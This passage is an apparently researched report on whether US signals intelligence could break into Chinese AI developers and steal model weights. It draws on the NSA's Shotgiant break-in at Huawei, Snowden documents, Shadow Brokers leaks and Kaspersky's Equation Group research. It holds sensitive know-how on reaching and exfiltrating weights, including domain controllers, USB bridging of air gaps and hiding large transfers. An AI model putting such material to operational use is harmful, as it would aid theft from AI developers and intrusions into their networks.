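# US signals-intelligence and cyber capacity to penetrate Chinese AI developers

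## What it would mean for US intelligence to reach a Chinese AI developer

The United States runs one of the world's largest electronic espionage organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA), and China has been among its main targets for decades. China also has the strongest developers of artificial intelligence outside the United States, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Public discussion of stolen AI has mostly dealt with theft by China from American laboratories, but models might also be stolen from Chinese developers. Leaked files and Chinese accusations going back more than a decade point to American break-ins at Chinese companies and institutions, with the telecommunications maker Huawei as the best-documented case. No public evidence shows that any Western agency has taken a Chinese AI model.

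US access to Chinese models would affect how long any country can stay ahead in AI. An essay in Lawfare about voluntary sharing notes that a model costs nothing to copy, so a laggard who receives the leader's model catches up at once. Theft would have the same effect. The American lead is already short. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) put Chinese models about half a year behind. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling and the copying of American models' abilities, though Anthropic would profit from both measures. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a scenario in which the laggard keeps stealing models and no large lead ever opens up, and adds that similar dynamics could apply with the two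 countries' roles reversed. Delaney also notes that a thief with too few chips may be unable to compete even with the same models. If each side expects the other to steal its best models, neither can count on a long lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that good security carries its own risk, because a rival that cannot catch up by stealing may turn to military force instead.

### What there is to steal

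A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and together with a fairly short program for combining them they make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) singles out weights for protection because they embody everything costly that went into training: the computing power, the collected and cleaned data, and the improvements in method. In some cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

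A thief who had only the source code, the programs that engineers write to train and run a model, would still have to pay for the training run. The same is true of training data, the text and other material from which the model learns. Researchers' know-how, such as which settings work and why a run failed, is harder to steal because much of it is in people's heads. Lohn compares the problem to copying the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are difficult to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that AI companies had grown so secretive that methods for training models more cheaply spread mainly when employees changed jobs. That may be changing, because companies now write down more of what their staff know so that AI systems can use it. Lohn expects this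 to make more of that knowledge accessible to hackers.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an operation to steal weights would make sense only for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

### The claim that leakage runs one way

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap" with the United States. The accusation mainly concerns distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Two months earlier, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) had named six Chinese developers. They alleged that the six had extracted billions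 of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities, but it does not copy the model's weights. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and criticized American "double standards".

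Insider theft is the other common example in this argument. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He took chip designs and training software, so this case did not involve a finished model either. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* sees the greater danger in models that American companies use internally but have not released, and War on the Rocks (2025) similarly warned that Beijing might reach the most advanced AI through espionage or sabotage. Lohn explains the motive. Because Anthropic had not put its Mythos model on general release, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. An American agency would likewise have to steal an unreleased Chinese model to learn its capabilities.

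*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the most explicit case that getting inside a Chinese laboratory is "probably much more difficult" than getting inside an American one. It argues that security at American laboratories is "shockingly lax", while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that they must assist at any time. That government also faces far fewer restrictions when it monitors people and organisations for spies.

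These are reasonable grounds for expecting a difference, but they mostly concern political systems, and a duty to help the state does not make a company's servers more secure. Heavy surveillance should make work harder for a recruited employee or a visiting agent, but it is less clear that it stops remote hacking from the United States. In discussing which signs of AI progress to watch, the same commentary mentions that senior American officials professed surprise at R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025. If they were candid, their surprise could be a sign of poor access, but it may be due as much to intelligence agencies not having been asked to look for such a model.

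In 2013, Aid reported in *Inside the NSA's Ultra-Secret Hacking Group*, citing confidential sources, that an NSA unit had been penetrating Chinese computer and telecommunications systems for almost 15 years. Chinese AI developers seem to consider themselves vulnerable. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that several Chinese laboratories raised the possibility of model theft in an industry report as early as 2021, and that Tencent has since described measures for protecting model weights.

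The comparison is complicated because American officials have long separated spying for the state, which they regard as legitimate, from stealing to benefit companies, which they do not. Lohn recalls optimism around a meeting between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that China might accept this distinction. Under it, the NSA could legitimately break into a Chinese AI company to learn what its models can do, but not pass what it finds to an American competitor. The AI Frontiers commentator calls the line between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets a fine one. It is even finer for model weights, because the copy an agency would want for testing is also the company's product.

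### The agencies

Signals intelligence is intelligence gathered from communications and electronic systems. NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* limits the agency's work to international terrorists and to foreign powers, organisations and persons, a description that a Chinese company readily fits. The authority comes from a presidential order, Executive Order 12333, and the NSA describes its work as giving the country an information advantage in competition as well as in crisis or conflict. NSA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Signals Intelligence (SIGINT)* mentions collection from "information systems" alongside communications, which would include files stored on a machine as well as messages in transit.

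An agency can intercept a phone call or an email without entering anyone's computer. But an AI model's weights mostly stay on machines the developer owns or rents, so to obtain them an outsider would almost certainly need either a network intrusion (unauthorised entry into a computer system to collect information from it) or a person inside the company.

The NSA's hacking unit is called Tailored Access Operations (TAO) in leaked documents and in Chinese reports. The agency set it up in 1997, according to *NSA's top-secret cyber squad* (Walker, 2013). After the German magazine Der Spiegel published internal documents about the unit in 2013, NSA officials issued a statement calling TAO "a unique national asset" and describing its work as computer network exploitation for foreign intelligence, as The Guardian reported in *NSA 'hacking unit' infiltrates computers around the world* (2013). Der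 Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) reported that the unit also intercepted electronics being shipped to targets and planted back doors in them.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency do most of the recruiting of human sources, as NSA's *Signals Intelligence* explains. The Intercept's *Core Secrets*, which draws on leaked files that touch on China and South Korea, reports that the NSA has also used secret operatives to get inside companies. US Cyber Command, the military's command for network operations, is based alongside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. It defends military networks and disrupts an enemy's, so it would matter more for sabotaging an AI project than for copying one. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the NSA's closest foreign partner. The two exchange intelligence under an arrangement that also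 includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the US could well receive anything Britain collected from a Chinese company.

### Four steps from knowledge to theft

"Penetrating" a developer can mean very different things. It helps to break the word into four steps:

1. Learning about a developer: its staff, money, chips, plans and results.
2. Entering its office network, where employees keep mail and documents.
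3. Reaching the systems that hold its weights.
4. Copying the weights out.

US intelligence can learn about a Chinese AI developer without breaking into its systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a covert AI project may leave a substantial money trail from buying chips and data-centre components, and that the important specialists number only in the hundreds or thousands, few enough to track. Testing the developer's model is more direct. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this the obvious way to measure Chinese capabilities but warns that rivalry between the two states makes it harder. Anyone can test a published model. An American official who knows a great deal about DeepSeek may therefore have learned it all lawfully and from outside the company.

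An intruder in the office network would learn internal test scores, release plans and who runs which cluster. The model weights are normally kept on separate training and storage machines that only some staff can log in to. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the American research institute RAND made reducing the number of people with such access a priority. Outsiders know little about how strictly Chinese developers separate these machines from the office network. At a lax company, a stolen password might open both, while at a careful one the intruder could read mail for years without reaching the weights.

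An intruder whose account can open a model's weights still has to copy them out of the developer's network. The weights of a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more. A defender who monitors outgoing traffic may notice a transfer of that size, but would probably not notice an intruder reading a few documents.

The steps measure how far an operation got, and an operation can skip some of them. A bribed engineer with the right permissions, for example, could copy weights without the operation ever touching the office network. Evidence that an operation reached one step doesn't show that it went further, so an infected laptop at an AI company shows only that someone got into that laptop.

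### Four kinds of evidence

Leaked internal documents come closest to direct proof, because officials wrote them for colleagues, not the public. The largest collection came from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who passed files to journalists in 2013. Their main weakness here is age, since they cannot show what the NSA has done about DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. They are also incomplete, and a unit presenting its work to superiors has reason to make it look good. Aid's figure of 15 years has weaker support, because it relies on unnamed people whose knowledge readers cannot test, although it fits well with a unit founded in 1997.

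Outside researchers, usually at security companies, work from what intruders leave behind, such as malicious software, the servers it contacts, and the hours when its operators are active. They use this evidence to attempt attribution, the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. Tools can be stolen or imitated and working hours can be faked, so a researcher may be certain that a break-in happened and still be guessing who did it. Security companies also have customers and home governments, which may affect whom they name.

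A victim government can examine the compromised machines itself, but it also has the most obvious motive to accuse and decides what evidence to show. Watching America's *TAO, the NSA's Secret Cell, Spying on the World for 15 Years* recounts that in 2013 the vice chairman of the Internet Society of China said Beijing held "mountains of data" proving American attacks. Nobody could verify this from his statement alone. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* describes an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who wrote that foreign intelligence agencies were collecting China's key data and trade secrets. The article's timing is also relevant, since it came out in the month of Xi's planned visit to Washington. The tools Chen listed, such as web crawlers and data mining, do not require a break-in. Accusations from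 Washington call for the same caution, because the House committees relied partly on classified briefings and put some of their material in a classified annex.

Official statements sometimes hint at the intelligence behind them, but agencies protect their sources, so readers can seldom tell whether a claim rests on secret information. In the distillation advisory, the NSA and its partners judged that the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That judgement could rest on intercepted messages or on an analyst's general view of how Chinese companies deal with the state. American AI companies could have supplied much of the rest of the advisory from their own account records.

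All four kinds share a bias, because successful operations usually stay hidden. The operations that become public are disproportionately old, botched or leaked, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has succeeded. If, for illustration, nine in ten successful thefts of weights stayed secret for a decade, ten years without a report would lower the odds that such a theft had occurred by only a tenth. The lack of reports wouldn't raise those odds either, so it is no reason to think that the NSA already holds an unreleased Chinese model.

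## Shotgiant, the NSA operation inside Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei makes phones, mobile networks, and the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. On 22 March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, citing files Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's Shenzhen headquarters in an operation code-named Shotgiant. The operation is the best public evidence that an American agency can get deep inside a leading Chinese technology company. The material the NSA reached included source code, the closest known equivalent of a model's weights.

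The Times story *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) traced American officials' distrust of Huawei back nearly a decade, to a RAND study that placed Huawei in a "digital triangle" of companies, institutes and government agencies working together in secret. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had been an engineer in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in the 1970s. In 2008 Washington stopped Huawei from buying the American firm 3Com, fearing that Huawei would alter computer code sold to the US military.

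### The break-in

Sanger and Perlroth report that the NSA started a covert programme against Huawei in 2007 and that Tailored Access Operations had found a way into the headquarters by 2010. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) dates the start of Shotgiant to the beginning of 2009. Both accounts could be right if the NSA began planning in 2007 and got in two years later. Der Spiegel also reported that the NSA could read staff email from January 2009 onwards, but the agency had access to the email archive, so it could have got in later and read old messages.

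Neither newspaper described how the unit got in. The Times withheld the technical details at the request of the Obama administration, which cited national security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA used a stolen password, a flaw in Huawei's software or tampered hardware, or judge whether the same method would work on another company. The request suggests that the administration considered the documents genuine.

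Huawei routed all its employees' email through a central office in Shenzhen, where the NSA had infiltrated the network. This gave the agency access to a large share of the company's correspondence, including messages from Ren and the chairwoman, Sun Yafang, though Sanger and Perlroth mention that analysts feared they were missing many of Ren's communications. The NSA also copied a list of 1,400 customers and internal documents for training engineers on Huawei's products. It had access to the source code of individual products too, according to a top-secret presentation that Der Spiegel saw.

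In one internal document, the NSA wrote that it had good access and "so much data that we don't know what to do with it", which is plausible because Huawei then had about 150,000 employees. Der Spiegel reported that the FBI and the White House intelligence coordinator were involved, which would make Shotgiant a wider government project.

William Plummer, a senior Huawei executive in the United States, told the Times that the company had no idea it was a target. If he was right, the NSA went undetected the whole time it had access, even though Huawei's business was building networks. But Plummer may not have known what Huawei's security staff knew, and neither newspaper established how long the access lasted.

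Shotgiant clearly covered two of the four steps set out earlier, learning about the company and entering its office network. Its access to source code, which is usually kept on development servers and not in the mail system, suggests that the NSA also reached systems comparable to those that hold an AI developer's weights. Whether the NSA copied the code is less clear than most retellings imply. *NSA Hacks Huawei* (Schneier, 2014), for example, summarises the reports as the agency "getting copies" of it, but Der Spiegel's English article describes the NSA as copying the customer list and the training documents and only "accessing" the source code.

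### What the NSA wanted from Huawei

One aim was to learn whether Huawei worked for the Chinese state, particularly the army. American officials had voiced this suspicion publicly for years without proving it, and email between Huawei's leaders was an obvious place to look for evidence. NSA analysts also hoped to learn about Beijing's own plans, which a firm close to the government might reveal.

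The NSA also wanted to use Huawei's equipment to spy on Huawei's customers. It listed Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba as high-priority targets, and some countries on its wider list of interests avoided buying American products. Whoever controls a router can copy the traffic that passes through it. An NSA memo quoted by The Washington Times (2021) compares a hacked router to a "local listening post" for passwords. It also describes weakening the encryption of private networks and replacing a router's operating system with an altered version.

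The stolen material would have suited this purpose well. An analyst reading the source code might find a mistake that lets an outsider take control, for example in how a device handles a login or a malformed message. A flaw in one router model could give access to every network that used it. The training documents would show how engineers set up the equipment, and the customer list would show which networks to try.

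The third aim was to prepare for attacks. Sanger and Perlroth reported that, if the president ordered it, the NSA could use the same equipment for "offensive cyberoperations", which disrupt or damage a network instead of spying on it. Spying and attacking require much of the same preparation, because an intruder who can copy a router's traffic can often also shut the router down.

BBC's *China wants explanation on allegations of US spying* (2014) cited Der Spiegel as saying the United States was positioned to launch offensive operations against China's leadership through Huawei's networks. TechCentral.ie's *Huawei hits out at reported NSA snooping* says the NSA was "contemplating an attack" on the Chinese government. Der Spiegel's English article describes spying, "a major intelligence offensive" whose targets included former president Hu Jintao and the trade ministry. It does not support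 the claim of a planned attack on the leadership, though the longer German version may have contained more.

### What the published slides show

The public can check only a small part of this. The Times published two slides with speaker's notes, which the Snowden Archive catalogues as NSA's *Huawei Surveillance Program notes* (2014) and dates to 2010. The first is numbered 9, so both probably come from a longer presentation. The slides are marked Top Secret but cleared for release to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

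Slide 9, titled "Why We Care", explains that "many of our targets communicate over Huawei produced products" and adds that the company's designs and its spread into new markets affect the NSA's access to communications. In the notes, the speaker worries that Huawei's equipment will give China the means to collect signals intelligence and mount denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a network until it stops working. This worry came from a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies.

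The other slide lists the NSA's tasks. The first was to determine whether Huawei was doing signals intelligence for China. The NSA also wanted to map the company's organisation and relationships, close gaps in its own knowledge, concentrate on the five priority countries, and use Huawei's presence to get into "networks of interest". It defined success, over a six-month timeline, as getting useful intelligence on the plans of Huawei's leaders, and possibly China's leaders, and collecting through computer network exploitation, its term for hacking to gather information. The notes describe Huawei as a big, messy target and divide it into the company, its technology and the places where customers had installed that technology.

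The slides confirm the NSA's interest in Huawei's ties to the state and in its customers abroad. But they describe intentions, and contain nothing about servers in Shenzhen, Ren's mail or source code. Those claims rest on documents that the two newspapers saw but did not print, a distinction HeraldNet drew at the time. The slides also do not mention the PLA or any American plan for offensive operations, and the only attacks they discuss are ones the NSA feared from China.

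The Times also combined two NSA passages into a sentence that nobody at the agency wrote. It joined a remark about knowing how to exploit Huawei's products, from the notes to one slide, to a phrase about gaining access to networks of interest, from the list on the other. The change is small and probably fair to the NSA's meaning, and the unpublished documents probably support the main story. Two newsrooms worked from the files, and their accounts of the break-in agree on nearly everything except the starting date.

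The NSA listed Huawei's research and development facilities among the gaps in its knowledge, alongside undersea cables and the company's supply chain. It was therefore interested in what Huawei was working on as well as what it had sold. An AI developer's research would likewise be a natural target.

The list ends with a plan to "document processes to be used later for targeting other non-partnerable companies", so in 2010 the NSA evidently planned to target companies besides Huawei. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, took "non-partnerable" to mean companies that do not cooperate with the NSA, which is the most natural reading. A Chinese AI developer would certainly qualify. The slide does not name the other companies, and nothing published so far shows whether the NSA documented these processes or used them again.

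### The search for links to the Chinese military

The published reporting does not establish whether the NSA found what it was looking for. Der Spiegel noted that the documents do not indicate whether the agency found signs of Chinese spying through Huawei's equipment. Sanger and Perlroth likewise found no answer to the larger question of whether Huawei was an independent company or a front for the army.

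Another leaked NSA briefing, which The Intercept's *PRC Information Warfare & Huawei* (2019) reproduces, makes stronger claims. It says Huawei has "affiliations" with the PLA, the Ministry of State Security (MSS, China's main civilian intelligence service) and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It also mentions "indications" that the Chinese government "may" use Huawei's position in foreign markets for its own signals intelligence. The briefing gives no evidence for either statement. Its most specific example is a 2008 upgrade to an undersea cable between the United States and Europe, work that a Japanese contractor had passed on to Huawei. The upgrade gave Huawei an opportunity to spy, but it isn't evidence that Huawei did so.

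The briefing contains company figures for 2008 and 2009, so it probably dates from about the time of the break-in. Together with the slides, it suggests that NSA analysts already believed Huawei had some connection to the Chinese state but did not know whether the company spied for it. WSWS went too far in concluding from the slides that the NSA had no evidence at all, since an agency can list a question as open while holding evidence it considers incomplete. Still, the question remained at the top of the list after perhaps three years of work.

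In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter asking the US government for a full investigation, and that November the House Intelligence Committee opened one. By then, according to Der Spiegel's dates, the NSA had been able to read Huawei's email for well over two years. The committee's unclassified report of October 2012 cited no evidence confirming the suspicions about Huawei, according to Sanger and Perlroth. The report still recommended blocking Huawei from acquisitions and mergers in the United States.

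Plummer argued in 2014 that, if the spying had happened, the NSA must know Huawei to be independent and should say so. His argument doesn't work, because an intelligence agency would be unlikely to clear a foreign company in public whatever it had found. But Washington later had strong reasons to publish any proof against Huawei, because it was pressing other countries to keep the company out of their networks. In February 2020 officials told reporters that Huawei could secretly get into networks it had built, but, as Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020) complained, they didn't say where. They may have been protecting sources, so the lack of detail is only modest evidence that Shotgiant found no proof.

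The NSA could read the chief executive's mail but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not establish whom he really worked for. An agency inside a Chinese AI developer might also struggle to learn what the government had asked the company to do. It would find it easier to learn how capable the company's models are, because test results are usually written down.

### The replies of 2014

In a statement that began "If the actions in the report are true", Huawei's global cyber security officer, John Suffolk, condemned the intrusion into the company's network and the monitoring of its communications. He also said, according to TechCentral.ie, that corporate networks are constantly attacked from many sides. Plummer called it ironic that the Americans had done to Huawei what they accused China of doing through Huawei. At a later briefing covered by eWeek, another executive described the mood as "business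 as usual".

The US government neither confirmed nor denied the break-in. A spokeswoman, Caitlin Hayden, repeated the distinction between spying for the state and spying for business. She said the United States does "not give intelligence we collect to U.S. companies" to make them more competitive or more profitable, and that "many countries cannot say the same".

Two days after the stories appeared, China's foreign ministry demanded an explanation, and Xi Jinping raised the matter with Barack Obama at a nuclear summit in The Hague. *China Demands Explanation from U.S. on Huawei Spying Report* (Blanchard, Brunnstrom and colleagues, 2014) reports that Xi heard the same assurance that Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser, gave reporters: "We don't share information with our companies."

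Neither newspaper reported that the NSA had passed anything to an American firm, so the denial may well be true. But it covers only what the agency does with material after collecting it. The NSA had its own reasons to want Huawei's customer list, marketing plans and source code. In its notes it treated Huawei's marketing as a clue to the company's intentions, and in its slides it treated Huawei's growth as a threat to American eavesdropping. A competitor such as Cisco would also want this material, so anyone watching the intrusion from inside Huawei would have found it hard to distinguish from industrial espionage.

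Jack Goldsmith, a former Bush administration official, wrote in a passage that Schneier quotes that the revelations made the distinction between spying for national security and stealing to help American companies look like "self-serving hairsplitting". That fairly describes how the policy looks from abroad, but a policy can be self-serving and still govern what agencies do. If this one does, stealing a Chinese model would not directly add to the American lead in commercial AI.

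### Beijing's statement of 2023

For nine years after the leaks, there were public complaints about them but no Chinese government account of the intrusion. The first came on 20 September 2023, when the MSS published an article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, about American hacking methods. The South China Morning Post's *US spy bureau NSA 'hacked Huawei HQ'* translates the article as saying that in 2009 the NSA's hacking unit "began to hack servers at Huawei headquarters and continued to monitor them". The newspaper treated this as Beijing's official acknowledgement of what Snowden had revealed.

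The MSS statement is useful, but it included no malicious software or server records from Huawei. Chinese investigators had nine years to examine the company's machines, and if they found such evidence from 2009, they could have published some of it. A Bloomberg report on TechCentral, a South African site, pointed out that the MSS also gave no details of attacks after 2009.

Other parts of the article repeated claims that were already public. The ministry cited reports from 2020 about X-Mode, an American company that sold phone location data to parties with links to the US military, and described another American data company, Anomaly Six. The ministry may also have taken the year 2009 from Der Spiegel. If so, it was officially endorsing the leak rather than reporting its own discovery. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023), the ministry also called the United States an "Empire of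 Hacking" and accused it of coercing other countries into removing Chinese technology companies from their networks.

Even so, the confirmation is some evidence of the break-in, because it was slightly against the interests of both Huawei and the Chinese government. Huawei had reasons to want customers to think its network was secure, and the government had reasons not to advertise a security failure at its best-known technology company. Together with the leaked files and the US government's refusal to deny the story, the confirmation leaves little reason to doubt that the NSA got in.

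### Source code as a precedent for weights

Software is largely what makes Huawei's routers useful. The company had more than 100,000 employees, including 45,000 in research and development according to the briefing in The Intercept, and much of their work became source code. Der Spiegel called source code "the holy grail of computer companies". Model weights are similarly important to an AI developer. Both are files on internal servers that took years of spending to produce, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals. In Shotgiant, the NSA therefore reached the most valuable digital property of a leading Chinese company, on the company's own premises.

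Model weights take up far more space than source code, which weakens the comparison with Huawei. For example, ten million lines of code at 40 characters each come to about 400 megabytes, while 600 billion weights at one byte each take up 600 gigabytes, or 1,500 times as much. Source code is small enough that an intruder who can read it can usually copy it unnoticed, so it matters little whether the NSA "accessed" Huawei's code or took it. With weights, the difference between reading and copying could decide whether an operation succeeds.

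Even part of a company's source code can be useful to a thief. Der Spiegel mentions only "individual" products, but the code for a single router might be enough to break into every network that uses it. By contrast, a partial copy of an AI model's weights is almost useless, because the calculations that produce each word use nearly all of the weights or, in some designs, a selection that changes from word to word. A thief interrupted while copying weights would probably not have a working model.

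The number of people with access also differs. Thousands of Huawei's engineers must have needed to open some part of the code, and each account was a possible way in. AI developers are much smaller, and few of their staff need to copy a finished model, which should make weights harder to reach.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Routers stay in service for years, so code that the NSA read in 2010 could have been useful long afterwards, but an unreleased AI model may be out of date within months. If the NSA did need two or three years to get from its first plans to a foothold in Shenzhen, that pace would be far too slow for stealing a particular model. The agency would probably have to be inside the developer's network before training finished.

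The break-in is also more than fifteen years old, and Chinese companies have known about it since 2014. Huawei responded at the time by calling on technology firms to agree on higher standards against spying, according to IBTimes UK's *China's Huawei Calls on Tech Firms to Unite Against NSA Spying*. Little is public about what it changed in its own network. The Washington Times claimed that the leaks ended the NSA's ability to spy on China. That is surely too broad, though a victim who learns of an intrusion will normally look for it. The MSS, by contrast, wrote of continued monitoring but gave no end date. Neither claim is detailed enough to show whether the NSA still had access to Huawei after 2014.

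## Leaked files and outside researchers on NSA targets in China

Besides Huawei, leaked files and security companies' research point to many other NSA targets in China, including universities, phone companies and the Chinese army's own hackers. This evidence does not depend on accusations by the Chinese government, though one report comes from Pangu Lab, a Chinese company. None of it names an AI developer as a target, and the operations all took place before 2017, before DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu were founded.

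### Networks that carry other people's traffic

While he was in Hong Kong in June 2013, Snowden gave the South China Morning Post documents about NSA attacks on computers over a four-year period. According to its article *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details*, they listed the computers' IP addresses, the dates of the attacks, and whether the NSA was still monitoring each machine. The targets included Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chinese mobile phone companies and Pacnet, a Hong Kong firm that owned more than 46,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The Register's *NSA hacked China's top carriers in hunt for SMS data* (2013) identified the phone companies as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which together had over a billion subscribers. Snowden claimed the NSA had collected millions of their customers' text messages.

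The NSA hacked at least 63 computers and servers at Tsinghua on a single day in January 2013, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in The Diplomat (2013). The university's research was not necessarily the target, because Tsinghua also houses the China Education and Research Network, one of the six main networks that carry the mainland's internet traffic. iTnews' *NSA hacked Pacnet, Chinese telcos* also lists the Chinese University of Hong Kong as a target, which hosts the exchange where the city's internet providers connect. All these targets carried other people's communications. "We hack network backbones", Snowden said in an interview quoted in Dow's *The NSA has been hacking Chinese systems for years* (2013). This gave the agency the traffic of hundreds of thousands of computers without having to break into each one.

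The newspaper described the documents but did not reproduce them, so readers can't tell whether the 63 machines were routers, mail servers or scientists' computers. They also can't tell from an address and a date what the NSA took. Snowden was facing extradition to the United States, which gave him a reason to publicise American spying on Hong Kong, but the NSA files he gave other newspapers have generally proved reliable. Telecompaper's *Snowden* reported that he dated the Pacnet operation to 2009 and said it had already ended.

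### Compromised servers and infected computers

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it claimed to have taken from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for hackers whom most of them identify with the NSA. On 31 October the Shadow Brokers released a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into. SiliconANGLE's *Shadow Brokers releases list of servers hacked by the NSA* (2016) counted 352 IP addresses and 306 domain names, with dates from August 2000 to August 2010.

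The servers were in 49 countries, and The Hacker News' *Shadow Brokers reveals list of Servers Hacked by the NSA* (2016) ranked China first, ahead of Japan and Korea. Educational institutions held 32 of the domains, about one in ten. The Hacker News placed all 32 in China and Taiwan, but SiliconANGLE gave 32 as the total for all countries, so the number in China could be smaller. Fortune (2016) also reported that the list included several Chinese universities and email providers.

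Many of these machines were probably relays. iTnews' *'Shadow Brokers' dumps list of NSA-hacked attack servers* described them as servers for staging attacks, most of them running the Solaris operating system. A relay hides the origin of an attack because the victim sees a connection from, for example, a campus in Beijing rather than from Maryland. But a relay can also be a target, and the security company Flashpoint concluded from the configuration files that the Equation Group had used the servers for covert reconnaissance, according to Nextgov's *The Shadow Brokers Post List of Allegedly Hacker Servers* (2016). A Chinese entry on the list is therefore evidence that the NSA could use the machine, but not that it wanted anything stored there.

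The list could also be partly false. *Shadow Brokers dump reveals NSA targets* (l33tdawg, 2016) pointed out that the Shadow Brokers signed it with the same digital key as their first release. Experts had judged the tools in that release genuine, so the signature shows that the list came from people who held real NSA tools, but they could still have altered the entries.

The Russian security company Kaspersky had found the Equation Group by a different route, through infected computers. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries and traced the group's activity back to at least 2001. The data came from Kaspersky's own security network and from web addresses the malware used to contact the hackers, which Kaspersky had taken over so that infected machines contacted it instead. Because Kaspersky controlled only a couple of dozen of about 300 such servers,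 and the malware was designed to delete itself, the company thought the real total over the years was probably in the tens of thousands.

Kaspersky's written list of affected countries includes Hong Kong but not mainland China. Elsewhere in the same report, Kaspersky describes a "large pool of victims in China" contacting one of the addresses it had taken over. The machines appeared to be Apple computers, judging by how they identified themselves, but Kaspersky had not found an Apple version of the malware. eWeek's *'Equation' Cyber-Espionage Group Likely Tied to NSA, Kaspersky Says* placed China among the group's main targets. China was probably an important target, but Kaspersky published no count of Chinese victims to show how important.

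The victims also included organisations working in nuclear research, nanotechnology, aerospace and encryption. Kaspersky did not break these sectors down by country, so its report does not establish that any Chinese research institute was among the victims. The report does show that the attackers were interested in scientists. Some people who attended a scientific conference in Houston later received by post a CD of the proceedings that infected their computers.

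Kaspersky found many of the infections on servers, including data warehouses and domain controllers, which manage staff accounts across an office network. At an AI developer, an intruder who controlled a domain controller could often log in as almost anyone. Kaspersky also found a program, which it called Fanny, that used infected USB sticks to carry commands into networks with no internet connection and bring back information about them. Keeping a developer's model weights on a disconnected network would therefore not put them entirely out of reach. But Fanny brought out only basic details about each system, and hundreds of gigabytes of weights would be much harder to move this way.

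Kaspersky did not name the NSA, but it found words that the programmers had left in their code by mistake. One of them, GROK, is also the name of a spying tool in NSA documents that Der Spiegel had published.

### Spying on the Chinese army's hackers

In January 2015 Der Spiegel published more of Snowden's documents. *The Digital Arms Race* (Appelbaum, Gibson et al., 2015) describes an NSA department, code-named Transgression, whose job was to trace foreign cyber attacks and, where possible, take whatever the rival spies had learned. The NSA called this "fourth party collection".

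One of the documents summarised by Parsons in *NSA Summaries* describes four ways the NSA could exploit rival hackers' operations. The agency could copy stolen data as it crossed a network the NSA was already watching, or break into the servers where the hackers collected it. It could take over their malware on a victim's computer, or replace it with its own. It could also keep the captured tools and reuse them, which saved time developing new ones.

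A presentation from June 2010 describes an NSA operation against hackers in China. One Chinese group had taken more than 2,500 files from two American defence contractors. The NSA's Tailored Access Operations got into several of the group's machines, including one that it attributed to the People's Liberation Army and believed the team leader was using. There it found details of future targets, data from earlier victims, source code, new hacking tools and enough personal information to build a profile of the leader. In 2011, according to Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015), the NSA also caught Chinese hackers stealing data from the United Nations and went on reading what they took.

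Army hackers presumably know more about intrusions than most engineers do, and the NSA still reached their source code, as it had at Huawei. But the hackers have to connect to foreign networks to do their work, and investigators can trace those connections. The machines that store an AI developer's weights have much less reason to connect to foreign networks. The account of this operation, like that of Shotgiant, comes from a unit describing its own success.

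Fourth-party collection could also let the NSA obtain a Chinese model without attacking its developer. If another country's spies had copied the weights, the agency could try to take them from those spies. Nothing public suggests this has happened.

In another document in the set, the NSA estimated that Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of sensitive American military and government information, more than 80 times the size of a 600-gigabyte model. They presumably took the data in many separate intrusions, and spreading out the transfers makes each one harder to notice. Someone stealing weights could also copy them in pieces, but would have to keep access until the last piece was out.

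### What a matching tool proves

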